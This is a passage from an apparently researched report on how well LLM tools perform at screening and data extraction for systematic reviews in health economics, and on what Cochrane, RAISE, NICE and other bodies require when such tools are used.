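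*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems on 86 published meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals. Each system received the research question and its PICO elements, and could search a collection of 140,585 PubMed articles. It then had to write a report listing the eligible studies and giving a conclusion. The researchers compared each list with the studies from the original meta-analysis that were in the collection.

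ProtoMA, the system that most resembled a standard review, used GPT-5.4 to write search queries, screen titles and abstracts, extract information and write the report. On average, it retrieved 79.3% of the correct studies and kept 49.0% of those, so its final list contained 39.3% of all the correct studies. Its conclusion had the same direction as the original (positive, negative or mixed) in 59% of cases. Across all 12 setups, this figure ranged from 51% to 62%. Random guessing among the three directions would be right a third of the time.

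ProtoMA's screening was far worse than that of most tools in the section on screening, probably partly because it wrote its own eligibility criteria and cut each abstract to 500 characters (roughly 80 words) before screening it. The result is weak evidence about how well GPT-5.4 can screen. But it shows the danger of automating everything, since someone who receives only the final report is unlikely to know that the system discarded most of each abstract.

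A better search would not have solved the problem. In a simpler setup, GPT-5.4 received 200 articles in one prompt and wrote the report directly. Those articles included 91.7% of the correct studies, but the reports listed only 48.4%. When the researchers supplied only the correct studies, the reports still listed just 48.0%, although the prompt did not limit the list's length. GPT-5.4 may have counted some of the missing studies as eligible without listing them, but a reader could not tell from the report.

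The most complete reports were less polished than some that missed more studies. Two "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly before writing, listed only 30% and 27% of the correct studies, but their reports scored about 4 out of 5 for organisation. Single-prompt reports scored between 2.5 and 3.1. An LLM gave these scores, which matched human ratings only loosely.

The setup that listed the most correct studies (51.2%) got the direction of the conclusion right less often than ProtoMA did. Reaching the expected conclusion is therefore little evidence that an automated review found the relevant studies. *MetaSyn* also did not test data extraction or statistical pooling, which could add errors.

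### Models that make the same mistakes

Having a second LLM check the first is inexpensive, but it helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of the relevant studies and the misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they miss the same studies, the share missed stays at 10%.

In Xie and colleagues' test, 24% of the correct studies were missing from the final lists of all 12 setups. If the setups had missed studies independently, the figure would have been about 0.1%. Half the setups used GPT-5.4, and the others used two other LLMs. The searches explain some of the overlap, because about 5% of the studies did not appear in any setup's search results. Other missed studies may have been hard to recognise from the abstract, in which case people reading the same abstracts might have missed them too.

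Repeated runs of one model also tend to miss the same studies. In the gaze review described earlier, the two GPT-5.4 runs had 40 missed studies in common. If their misses had been independent, the number would have been about 9.

For data extraction, *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* tested combining several models and asking a model to reflect on its own answers. Neither worked as well as customising the prompt. Since all the models tended to leave out key information, combining them could fill only some of the gaps.

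### Dividing the work between people and AI

A person and an LLM are more likely to make different mistakes. This table compares several ways to combine them, using the earlier screening example of 3,000 records, 40 of them relevant. The tool finds 95% of the relevant records, one person finds 87% and two people find 97.5%. Reading an abstract takes a minute, and any study that a person or the tool selects stays in the review for now.

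| Arrangement | Hours people spend on abstracts | Relevant studies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 100 | 1 |
| One person and the tool, deciding separately | 50 | 0.3 to 2 |
| Two people and the tool, deciding separately | 100 | 0 to 1 |
| The tool, with a person verifying every decision | 50 | 0.3 to 2 |
| The tool, with a person checking 300 exclusions | 5 | About 2 |

The lower figure in each range assumes the person's mistakes are independent of the tool's. The upper figure assumes the worst case, in which the person misses everything the tool misses. The hours exclude time spent settling disagreements and reading full texts.

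Replacing one of two reviewers with the tool halves the reviewer hours and may also reduce the number of missed studies, but the second benefit depends on the tool's 95% recall. If recall were 50%, the tool would miss 20 of the 40 studies, and the person and tool together would miss between 2.6 and 5.2.

The second and fourth arrangements take the same time and have the same range, but a person who verifies the tool's decisions sees each one before making their own, which makes the upper end of the range more likely. If someone is going to read every abstract anyway, it makes sense to hide the tool's decision until they have made theirs.

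### Using GPT-5 as a third reviewer

*Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested the third arrangement on 251 full papers for three orthopaedic reviews. Two people and GPT-5 each screened every paper separately, and a senior researcher settled all disagreements.

The two people disagreed with each other on seven papers, and GPT-5's decision matched the senior researcher's on all seven. GPT-5 disagreed with both people on another seven:

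| GPT-5's decision | Papers | Who was right |
|---|---|---|
| Included a paper that both people had excluded | 1 | GPT-5 |
| Included a paper that both people had excluded | 1 | The two people |
| Excluded a paper that both people had included | 3 | GPT-5 |
| Excluded a paper that both people had included | 2 | The two people |

GPT-5 was therefore right about four of the seven. Using it added one eligible study and removed three ineligible ones. This was worth the $5.71 total cost of the runs and the extra work for a senior researcher, who had to look at seven more papers. GPT-5's two wrong exclusions did no harm because people had already included those papers, but both studies would have been lost if GPT-5 had worked alone.

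But the study probably overstates how complete the result was. Vivekanantha and colleagues assumed that GPT-5 and both people were right whenever all three agreed, so they did not count mistakes that all three made. GPT-5 had also screened the 4,353 abstracts by itself beforehand. The two people never saw any relevant studies it rejected, which may have included those it was worst at recognising.

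### What a sample of exclusions can prove

Checking a sample is the cheapest arrangement, but it gives much less assurance than it seems to. In the example, the tool rejects 2,370 records. A reviewer re-reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no relevant studies. If *p* is the share of exclusions that are wrong, the chance of this result is roughly $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with an empty sample of *n* records:

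$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. An error rate of 1% across 2,370 studies would mean about 24 missed studies. With only 40 relevant studies in all, the sample cannot rule out that the tool missed more than half of them.

The check would also often miss smaller problems. If the tool had wrongly rejected 10 of the 40 studies, there would be a 26% chance that the sample included none of them. With 2 wrong rejections, the chance would be 76%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those two, the reviewer would have to re-read about 1,840 of the 2,370 records and recognise any wrongly rejected study among them.

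Reviewers could instead re-read the records that the tool came closest to accepting. They will probably find more errors per hour this way, but if they find none, they will have learned little about the remaining records.

Sampling works better when errors are common. If a tool gets 5% of 1,000 extracted values wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15 of the 50 errors, enough to reveal the problem. The remaining errors, roughly 35, stay in the table until someone checks the rest of the values.

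### Why people overlook errors in AI output

Reviewers who check every item can still miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as accepting a median cost where the economic model needs a mean. An error of omission is overlooking a problem that the tool did not flag, such as a utility missing from the table.

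The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, a task similar to checking extracted data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. Both conditions are common in HEOR. A reviewer can often accept an extracted cost with one click, but to correct it they must find the right table in the paper. People who choose to use an AI tool also probably think well of it.

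Direct evidence from systematic reviews is mixed. In the time-and-motion study that Baser describes, people working with AI had lower recall than people working alone. The AI alone missed more than half of the relevant publications, so people may have accepted some of its wrong rejections, but the study was not designed to test this explanation. In Gartlehner and colleagues' test of data extraction, AI with a human check was at least as accurate as people alone, so any automation bias did not outweigh the benefit of the tool.

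How many errors remain depends on both the tool and the person checking it. If a tool gets a share *e* of *n* values wrong, and the checker catches a share *c* of those errors, then

$$\text{errors left} = n \times e \times (1 - c)$$

A tool that is wrong 5% of the time makes three errors in 60 inputs on average, and a checker who catches 60% of them leaves 1.2. A tool that is wrong only 2% of the time also leaves 1.2 errors if the checker trusts its good record and accepts everything.

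Research on other AI-assisted decisions suggests when explanations might help reviewers. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. For example, a reviewer can easily check a quotation containing a trial's sample size, whereas a persuasive paragraph on why missing data did not bias the trial is hard to check and may just make the reviewer less critical.

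Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. This would take too long for every number in a review, but a company could do it for the ten inputs that affect the ICER most. To estimate *c*, it could also plant a few known errors in the extraction table and count how many the checker finds.

### Cochrane's platform study

Most tests so far cover one tool at one point in time, and few measure whether the tool's errors change a review's conclusions. Cochrane is running a larger study, CESAR, to address both problems. Its protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues), appeared in August 2026.

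CESAR is modelled on the adaptive platform trials that tested COVID-19 treatments. Such a trial compares several treatments with one shared control group, and can add or drop treatments without starting again. In CESAR, the treatments are AI tools and the control is the conventional method, in which two trained researchers do each step independently. The study tests the tools, both with human help and fully automated, on abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews.

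Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and put five more on a reserve list. An April 2026 presentation, Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, gives the rules for dropping a tool:

| Measure | Drop the tool if the estimate is | Or if even the most favourable end of the 95% interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, screening | Below 80% | Below 95% |
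| Specificity, full-text screening | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Recall, data extraction | Below 90% | Below 98% |
| Major errors, data extraction | Above 3% | Above 2.5% |

As Gartlehner explains in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, the field has not agreed on what is good enough, so the screening and extraction limits draw partly on a survey of what people who work on reviews expect from AI. A tool can stay in the study without meeting the stricter standard. For example, a tool that finds 18 of 20 relevant studies has a recall of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. It passes both screening rules, but its true recall could easily be below 80%.

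The study will also run each fully automated task ten times in a day to see how much the results vary. It will trace how errors affect the pooled results and the reviewers' confidence in them, which is its most useful part for funding decisions. Gartlehner describes it as the first study to try to measure these effects.

CESAR's analysis is exploratory, and its 10 to 15 reviews may include few cases in which an error changes a conclusion. The reviews are of the kind that Cochrane publishes, so the results may not apply to cost studies. The study also has an institutional conflict of interest, because RTI International, one of Gartlehner's employers, has owned a stake in Nested Knowledge since 2024. Gartlehner reports no personal interest in either tool.

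Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026, but none seem to have appeared by early December.

### Do the time savings survive the checking?

*Evaluating AI performance in systematic literature reviews for HEOR* lists double screening and the validation of extracted data among the most resource-intensive parts of a review. A tool can therefore appear to save a lot of time just because nobody repeats those checks. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of such tools, writing prompts and verifying the output may also cancel out the gains. CESAR avoids this problem by measuring time from the start of a task until someone has verified the output.

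Using AI for data extraction still seems to save some time when people check the output. In Gartlehner and colleagues' test, a process that included a human check saved 41 minutes per study. If a team needed another 20 hours to write and test its prompts, it would break even after about 30 studies. It would save only about 7 hours on a review of 40 studies, but it could reuse the prompts when it updates the review.

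In screening, the time saved depends on which human reading the tool replaces. In the earlier example, replacing one of two reviewers saves 50 hours. Replacing both and checking 300 exclusions saves 95 hours, but most of the extra 45 hours comes from not looking for missed studies.

Checking the inputs of an economic model takes less time by comparison. At ten minutes per input, tracing 60 inputs back to the original papers, rather than to the extraction table, would take ten hours. Henderson and colleagues estimate that AI saved them about 90 hours on their cancer model. The checking would take about a ninth of that time and give the company a good chance of catching a utility of 0.8 that should have been 0.7.

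## Which uses health agencies and review organisations accept

How much checking a company needs to do depends partly on what the readers of its evidence expect. Organisations that publish systematic reviews now have fairly specific guidance for each task. HTA bodies mostly set general conditions, and much of what they have published on AI is advice.

### The five RAISE categories

The most detailed guidance is Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE), a set of three papers by more than 30 people from review organisations around the world. Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* reports that the group started with a survey that drew 164 responses and released the first version of the guidance in September 2024. The March 2026 version of the third paper sorts uses of AI into five categories. Cochrane has reproduced the definitions, and Ella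 Flemyng's *Right tool, right job* describes what reviewers should disclose for each category.

| Category | What reviewers may do with the output | What they should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use it directly, allowing for known limitations | The use, with a brief justification |
| Human verification required | Use it after a person has checked it, typically all of it | How they checked it |
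| Requires validation within the review | Use it if the tool performs well enough in a test on this review | How they tested the tool |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Treat it as a starting point to rework extensively, or as an addition to the usual method | Full details, including any validation |
| Not acceptable for use | Nothing | Not applicable |

Verifying an LLM's output is different from validating the tool. Suppose an LLM extracts 1,000 values from a set of papers. To verify them, a person checks all 1,000 against the papers. To validate the tool, a person might extract 200 of the values separately and compare them with the LLM's. If the LLM does well enough, the team can use the other 800 unchecked.

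### Ratings for each task

The RAISE group rates each combination of task and tool, because a program that counts keywords has different weaknesses from an LLM. Cochrane's excerpt covers the start of a review:

| Task | Type of tool | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest review questions | LLM | Human verification required |
| Draft the protocol | LLM | Human verification required |
| Explore the literature | Software that groups papers by topic | Acceptable |
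| Explore the literature | AI agents, such as Elicit | Acceptable |
| Find terms for a search query | Software that counts keywords and index terms | Acceptable |

Flemyng writes that the current recommendation for every LLM tool is to "proceed with mitigations", meaning reviewers must verify the output or validate the tool. Agents are rated "acceptable", but only for getting an early sense of the literature, and the RAISE group advises against using them for the formal search.

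For later stages, Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* gives the company's own reading of RAISE, which it describes as incomplete and unofficial:

| Task | Type of tool | Rating, as Nested Knowledge reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a full search query | AI agent | Exploratory and supplementary |
| Screen abstracts and full texts | LLM | Requires validation |
| Extract data | LLM | Requires validation |
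| Judge risk of bias | LLM | Requires validation |
| Label themes in qualitative studies | LLM | Requires validation |
| Draft text about the findings | LLM | Exploratory and supplementary |
| Pool results across studies | Standard statistical software | Acceptable |
| Pool results across studies | LLM | Not acceptable |

Thomas and Hair, who helped write RAISE, also put screening, data extraction and quality assessment under validation, so Nested Knowledge is probably right on that point. Its reading of the rules for extraction is more doubtful, because it first reports that people should both review the LLM's output and evaluate the tool in its new setting, then tells its customers that they can do either. For the costs and utilities in an economic model, doing both is safer, because a tool that passes a test can still get one of those few numbers wrong.

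RAISE covers only reviews, so it contains no ratings for building an economic model or analysing hospital records. Companies have much less specific guidance for those tasks, although mistakes in them can change the ICER as much as mistakes in a review.

### Reasons for the strictest ratings

The RAISE group objects to LLMs pooling results because summarising studies is different from synthesising them. Synthesis involves deciding whether the studies are similar enough to combine and testing whether the result holds under other assumptions, and an LLM that summarises text does neither.

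Suppose two small trials of a drug each found a survival gain of 4 months and a large trial found 1 month. If the large trial has 70% of the statistical weight, the pooled gain is 1.9 months (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4). An LLM might write that most trials found a gain of about 4 months, which is true but does not reflect the pooled result.

This rating still allows network meta-analyses like those described earlier, in which Claude wrote the code and statistical software did the calculations. Reviewers may use an LLM to write such code if they document it and know enough statistics to check it, but they have to decide themselves which trials to combine.

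Search has a strict rating because AI search tools often don't show which sources they searched or how much they covered. According to Nested Knowledge, some have found fewer than half the studies that a conventional search found, as Elicit did in Lau and Golder's test. The RAISE group is also sceptical of rules for when to stop reading a ranked list of abstracts, because most overstate how many of the relevant studies have been found, and reviewers who follow them can miss some.

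Risk-of-bias assessment is hard to automate because human reviewers often disagree, so developers lack reliable answers to train or test a tool on. The group also considers the risk of fabrication high for this task.

### The same output can be acceptable for one purpose only

In *Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues*, Hollands, Shemilt and Thomas (2026) apply the "exploratory" category to evidence maps, which show how much research exists on each part of a topic. With an LLM, researchers can produce a rough map in days or weeks instead of months, and then use it to help policymakers decide what a full review should cover.

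Hollands and colleagues consider this use responsible even if nobody has established the map's accuracy. Using the same map to identify gaps and commission new research would not be acceptable, because the decision would depend on the map being right. Similarly, a company could use a rough map to plan its review of lung cancer costs, but it should not tell NICE that no study has measured utilities in previously treated patients just because the map shows none.

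Hollands and colleagues suggest testing the LLM before it screens the rest of the records by comparing its decisions with human ones on a sample of, say, more than 100. This may be enough for a broad map. But in the earlier screening example, where 40 of 3,000 records are relevant, 100 random records would contain only one or two relevant studies, too few to measure recall.

### What review organisations require of authors

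RAISE is advice, but Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence have based a policy for their authors on it. Their joint position statement (Flemyng et al., 2025) allows authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. The statement also requires human oversight of AI and holds authors responsible for the result.

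Authors have to declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including AI used for screening, data extraction, risk-of-bias ratings and plain-language summaries. They generally don't have to declare AI used for spelling, grammar or the structure of the manuscript. If Baser is right, many companies assume roughly the opposite, that they must disclose who wrote the text but not how they screened the studies.

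The declaration should include the tool's name and version, the date of use, the reasons for trusting it, its limitations, and any interest the authors have in it. The organisations also want authors to share prompts and outputs where practical.

Flemyng also lists warning signs that reviewers should look for before choosing a tool, such as performance claims that rest only on the developer's own studies. Much of the evidence on LLMs in economic modelling fits this description, since consultancies and software companies ran most of the tests.

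Another warning sign is a lack of published validation in a relevant setting. Even a tool with good average results can fail on a particular review. The software company Covidence explains in *Beyond evaluation* that it withheld a screening feature with an average recall of 98% because recall fell as low as 66% in some reviews. In a review with 40 relevant studies, 66% recall would mean missing about 14.

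There is no agreed standard for acceptable performance. Even two accounts of Cochrane's platform study differ slightly, with Cochrane giving the minimum recall for data extraction as 90% in one and 92% in the other.

### What NICE asks of companies

NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024) covers AI in general, including machine learning, and applies to companies and to the external groups that review their submissions. It does not rate individual tasks or set a minimum accuracy. NICE wants companies to use AI only where it has demonstrable value, and to present more explainable methods first if those might be robust enough.

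If the company with the lung cancer drug used an LLM, NICE would expect it to:

- discuss its plans with NICE beforehand
- declare the use, explain why it chose the method and describe what people did
- validate the method and present the results
- report the risks it found and how it dealt with them
- show how it protected the system from tampering, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document
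- check that it has the right to put copyrighted papers into the tool.

NICE treats estimating how well one treatment works compared with another as a higher-risk use, because the estimate can strongly influence the decision. It wants the company to run sensitivity analyses, check the result with other methods and compare it with the clinical evidence. For machine-learning methods, it ideally wants independent tests on simulated data, planned in advance and run without seeing the study's outcomes, which makes it harder to choose a method for favouring the drug.

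The most firmly worded requirement, which concerns medical records, is that companies "must" report in detail any AI they used to extract or prepare real-world data. Most of the others use "should".

The statement is still labelled "version 1.0" and dated 15 August 2024, but it cites research from 2025 and recommends ELEVATE-GenAI, a reporting checklist. NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, a separate page with almost the same text, omits this recommendation. A company that follows the statement should therefore save a dated copy.

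The 19 principles in NICE's 2025 report on economic modelling are more specific to LLMs, but they are exploratory. NICE is also developing a framework called "AI Methods for Evidence", which it plans to update as the technology changes. The framework will start with principles for all uses of AI and guidance on the most important uses. NICE intends its new guidance to replace the position statement.

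### Canada and Germany

Canada's Drug Agency published a position statement in 2025 that closely follows NICE's. Like NICE, it expects companies to justify and declare their use of AI and to keep people involved, so a company that prepares a full account of its AI use for NICE can probably reuse most of it in Canada.

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) assesses the evidence on new drugs. Claudia Lenkewitz, an information specialist there, co-wrote RAISE and helped teach reviewers how to apply it (Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*). They were asked to imagine two medical students, one who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper and one who scored 68% honestly. An LLM tested on published reviews may be like the first student, because its training data may have included the answers.

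This was a training session, so it does not set IQWiG's rules for companies. But it suggests that at least some people at the institute will look for the same things Cochrane does.

### What is binding

| Document | Who it is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE | Anyone who writes, publishes or builds tools for reviews | Advice |
| Joint position statement | Authors publishing with the four organisations | In effect, a condition of publication |
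| NICE position statement | Companies and external groups | Preliminary guidance |
| NICE modelling principles | Modellers | Exploratory, does not commit NICE |
| Canadian position statement | Companies | The agency's expectations |
| Data protection and copyright law | Everyone | Legally binding |

*Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) describes NICE position statements, including the one on AI, as preliminary guidance on methods still in development. NICE sets out its established methods in its manuals and may update the appraisal manual to cover AI.

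The advice can still have practical effects. A committee that can't tell how a company selected its studies or derived its survival estimates has good reason to trust that evidence less, and this matters most when the ICER is close to the threshold.

RAISE may also become more influential in the United States. In April 2026, Thomas and Hair presented it to a National Academies project that is updating its standards for systematic reviews. They proposed the four organisations' main expectations as a basis for the AI section.

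### The ELEVATE-GenAI checklist

An ISPOR working group published ELEVATE-GenAI in 2025 to help researchers report how they used LLMs in HEOR. Unlike RAISE, it also covers economic models and real-world evidence. It has ten domains:

| Domain | What researchers report |
|---|---|
| Model characteristics | The LLM's name, version and developer |
| Accuracy | How closely the output matches correct answers |
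| Comprehensiveness | Whether the output covers everything the task requires |
| Factuality | Whether facts and references are real |
| Reproducibility and generalisability | Prompts, settings and code, and whether the method works elsewhere |
| Robustness | Whether small changes, such as typing errors or a reworded prompt, alter the output |
| Fairness and bias | Whether the output is worse or unfair for some groups |
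| Deployment and efficiency | The equipment, time and cost involved |
| Calibration and uncertainty | Whether the LLM is right as often as its stated confidence implies |
| Security and privacy | How the team protected personal and confidential data |

Robustness and bias matter a lot for funding decisions. An extraction is hard to rely on if rewording the prompt changes it. As in the medical records example, errors concentrated in one treatment group can hide a drug's entire benefit.

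A complete report can describe an inaccurate analysis. A team that fully described its model, prompts and tests, and reported that its tool missed 40% of the relevant studies, would satisfy the checklist better than a team that found every study but described nothing. The second team's review would be more accurate, but outsiders would have no way to tell.

Even a full report of an LLM's accuracy may not show whether the most important values are wrong. A company could report that its LLM extracted 97% of values correctly without knowing that the utility value for its own drug was among the other 3%.

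### Does strict checking cancel the benefit?

Some researchers worry that these demands cancel out the time AI is supposed to save. A person who has to verify every screening decision reads as many abstracts as they would have without the tool. Validation also takes time at the start, and Flemyng and colleagues acknowledge that authors must decide whether the effort is worth the potential gain.

Testing a tool on a random sample of records has the same weakness as checking a sample of its exclusions. In the review with 3,000 records and 40 relevant studies, a tool that performed as badly as Covidence's did in its worst reviews would miss 14 studies. People would need to screen about 19% of the records, or 580, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 14. If the tool missed only 3, they would need to screen about 63%, or 1,900. Validation can therefore reveal a very bad tool with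 a fairly small sample, but to confirm that a tool is very good, people would have to do most of the screening it was meant to replace.

The argument for strict checking is that the company, not the LLM, is accountable. If a missed trial makes a drug look better than it is, patients and the health service bear the consequences, and the committee usually can't repeat the review to catch the error. Cochrane's rapid reviews group warns in *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* that pressure for speed makes AI especially appealing and potentially risky.

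A company can be accountable for work without redoing it, as it is when it relies on its contractors' training and record. But it can also ask a contractor why they excluded a study and expect a reasonably honest answer. An LLM's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, and the model's performance can change when the vendor updates it.

The disagreement is greatest over screening. In Gartlehner and colleagues' test of data extraction, AI saved time even when a person checked its output, so reviewers can remain accountable for that task and still work faster. For screening in rapid reviews, where one person often works alone, Flemyng and colleagues suggest adding AI as a second reviewer. This saves no time compared with one person screening alone, but the AI can catch some of that person's mistakes, and the review doesn't depend on it finding every relevant study.
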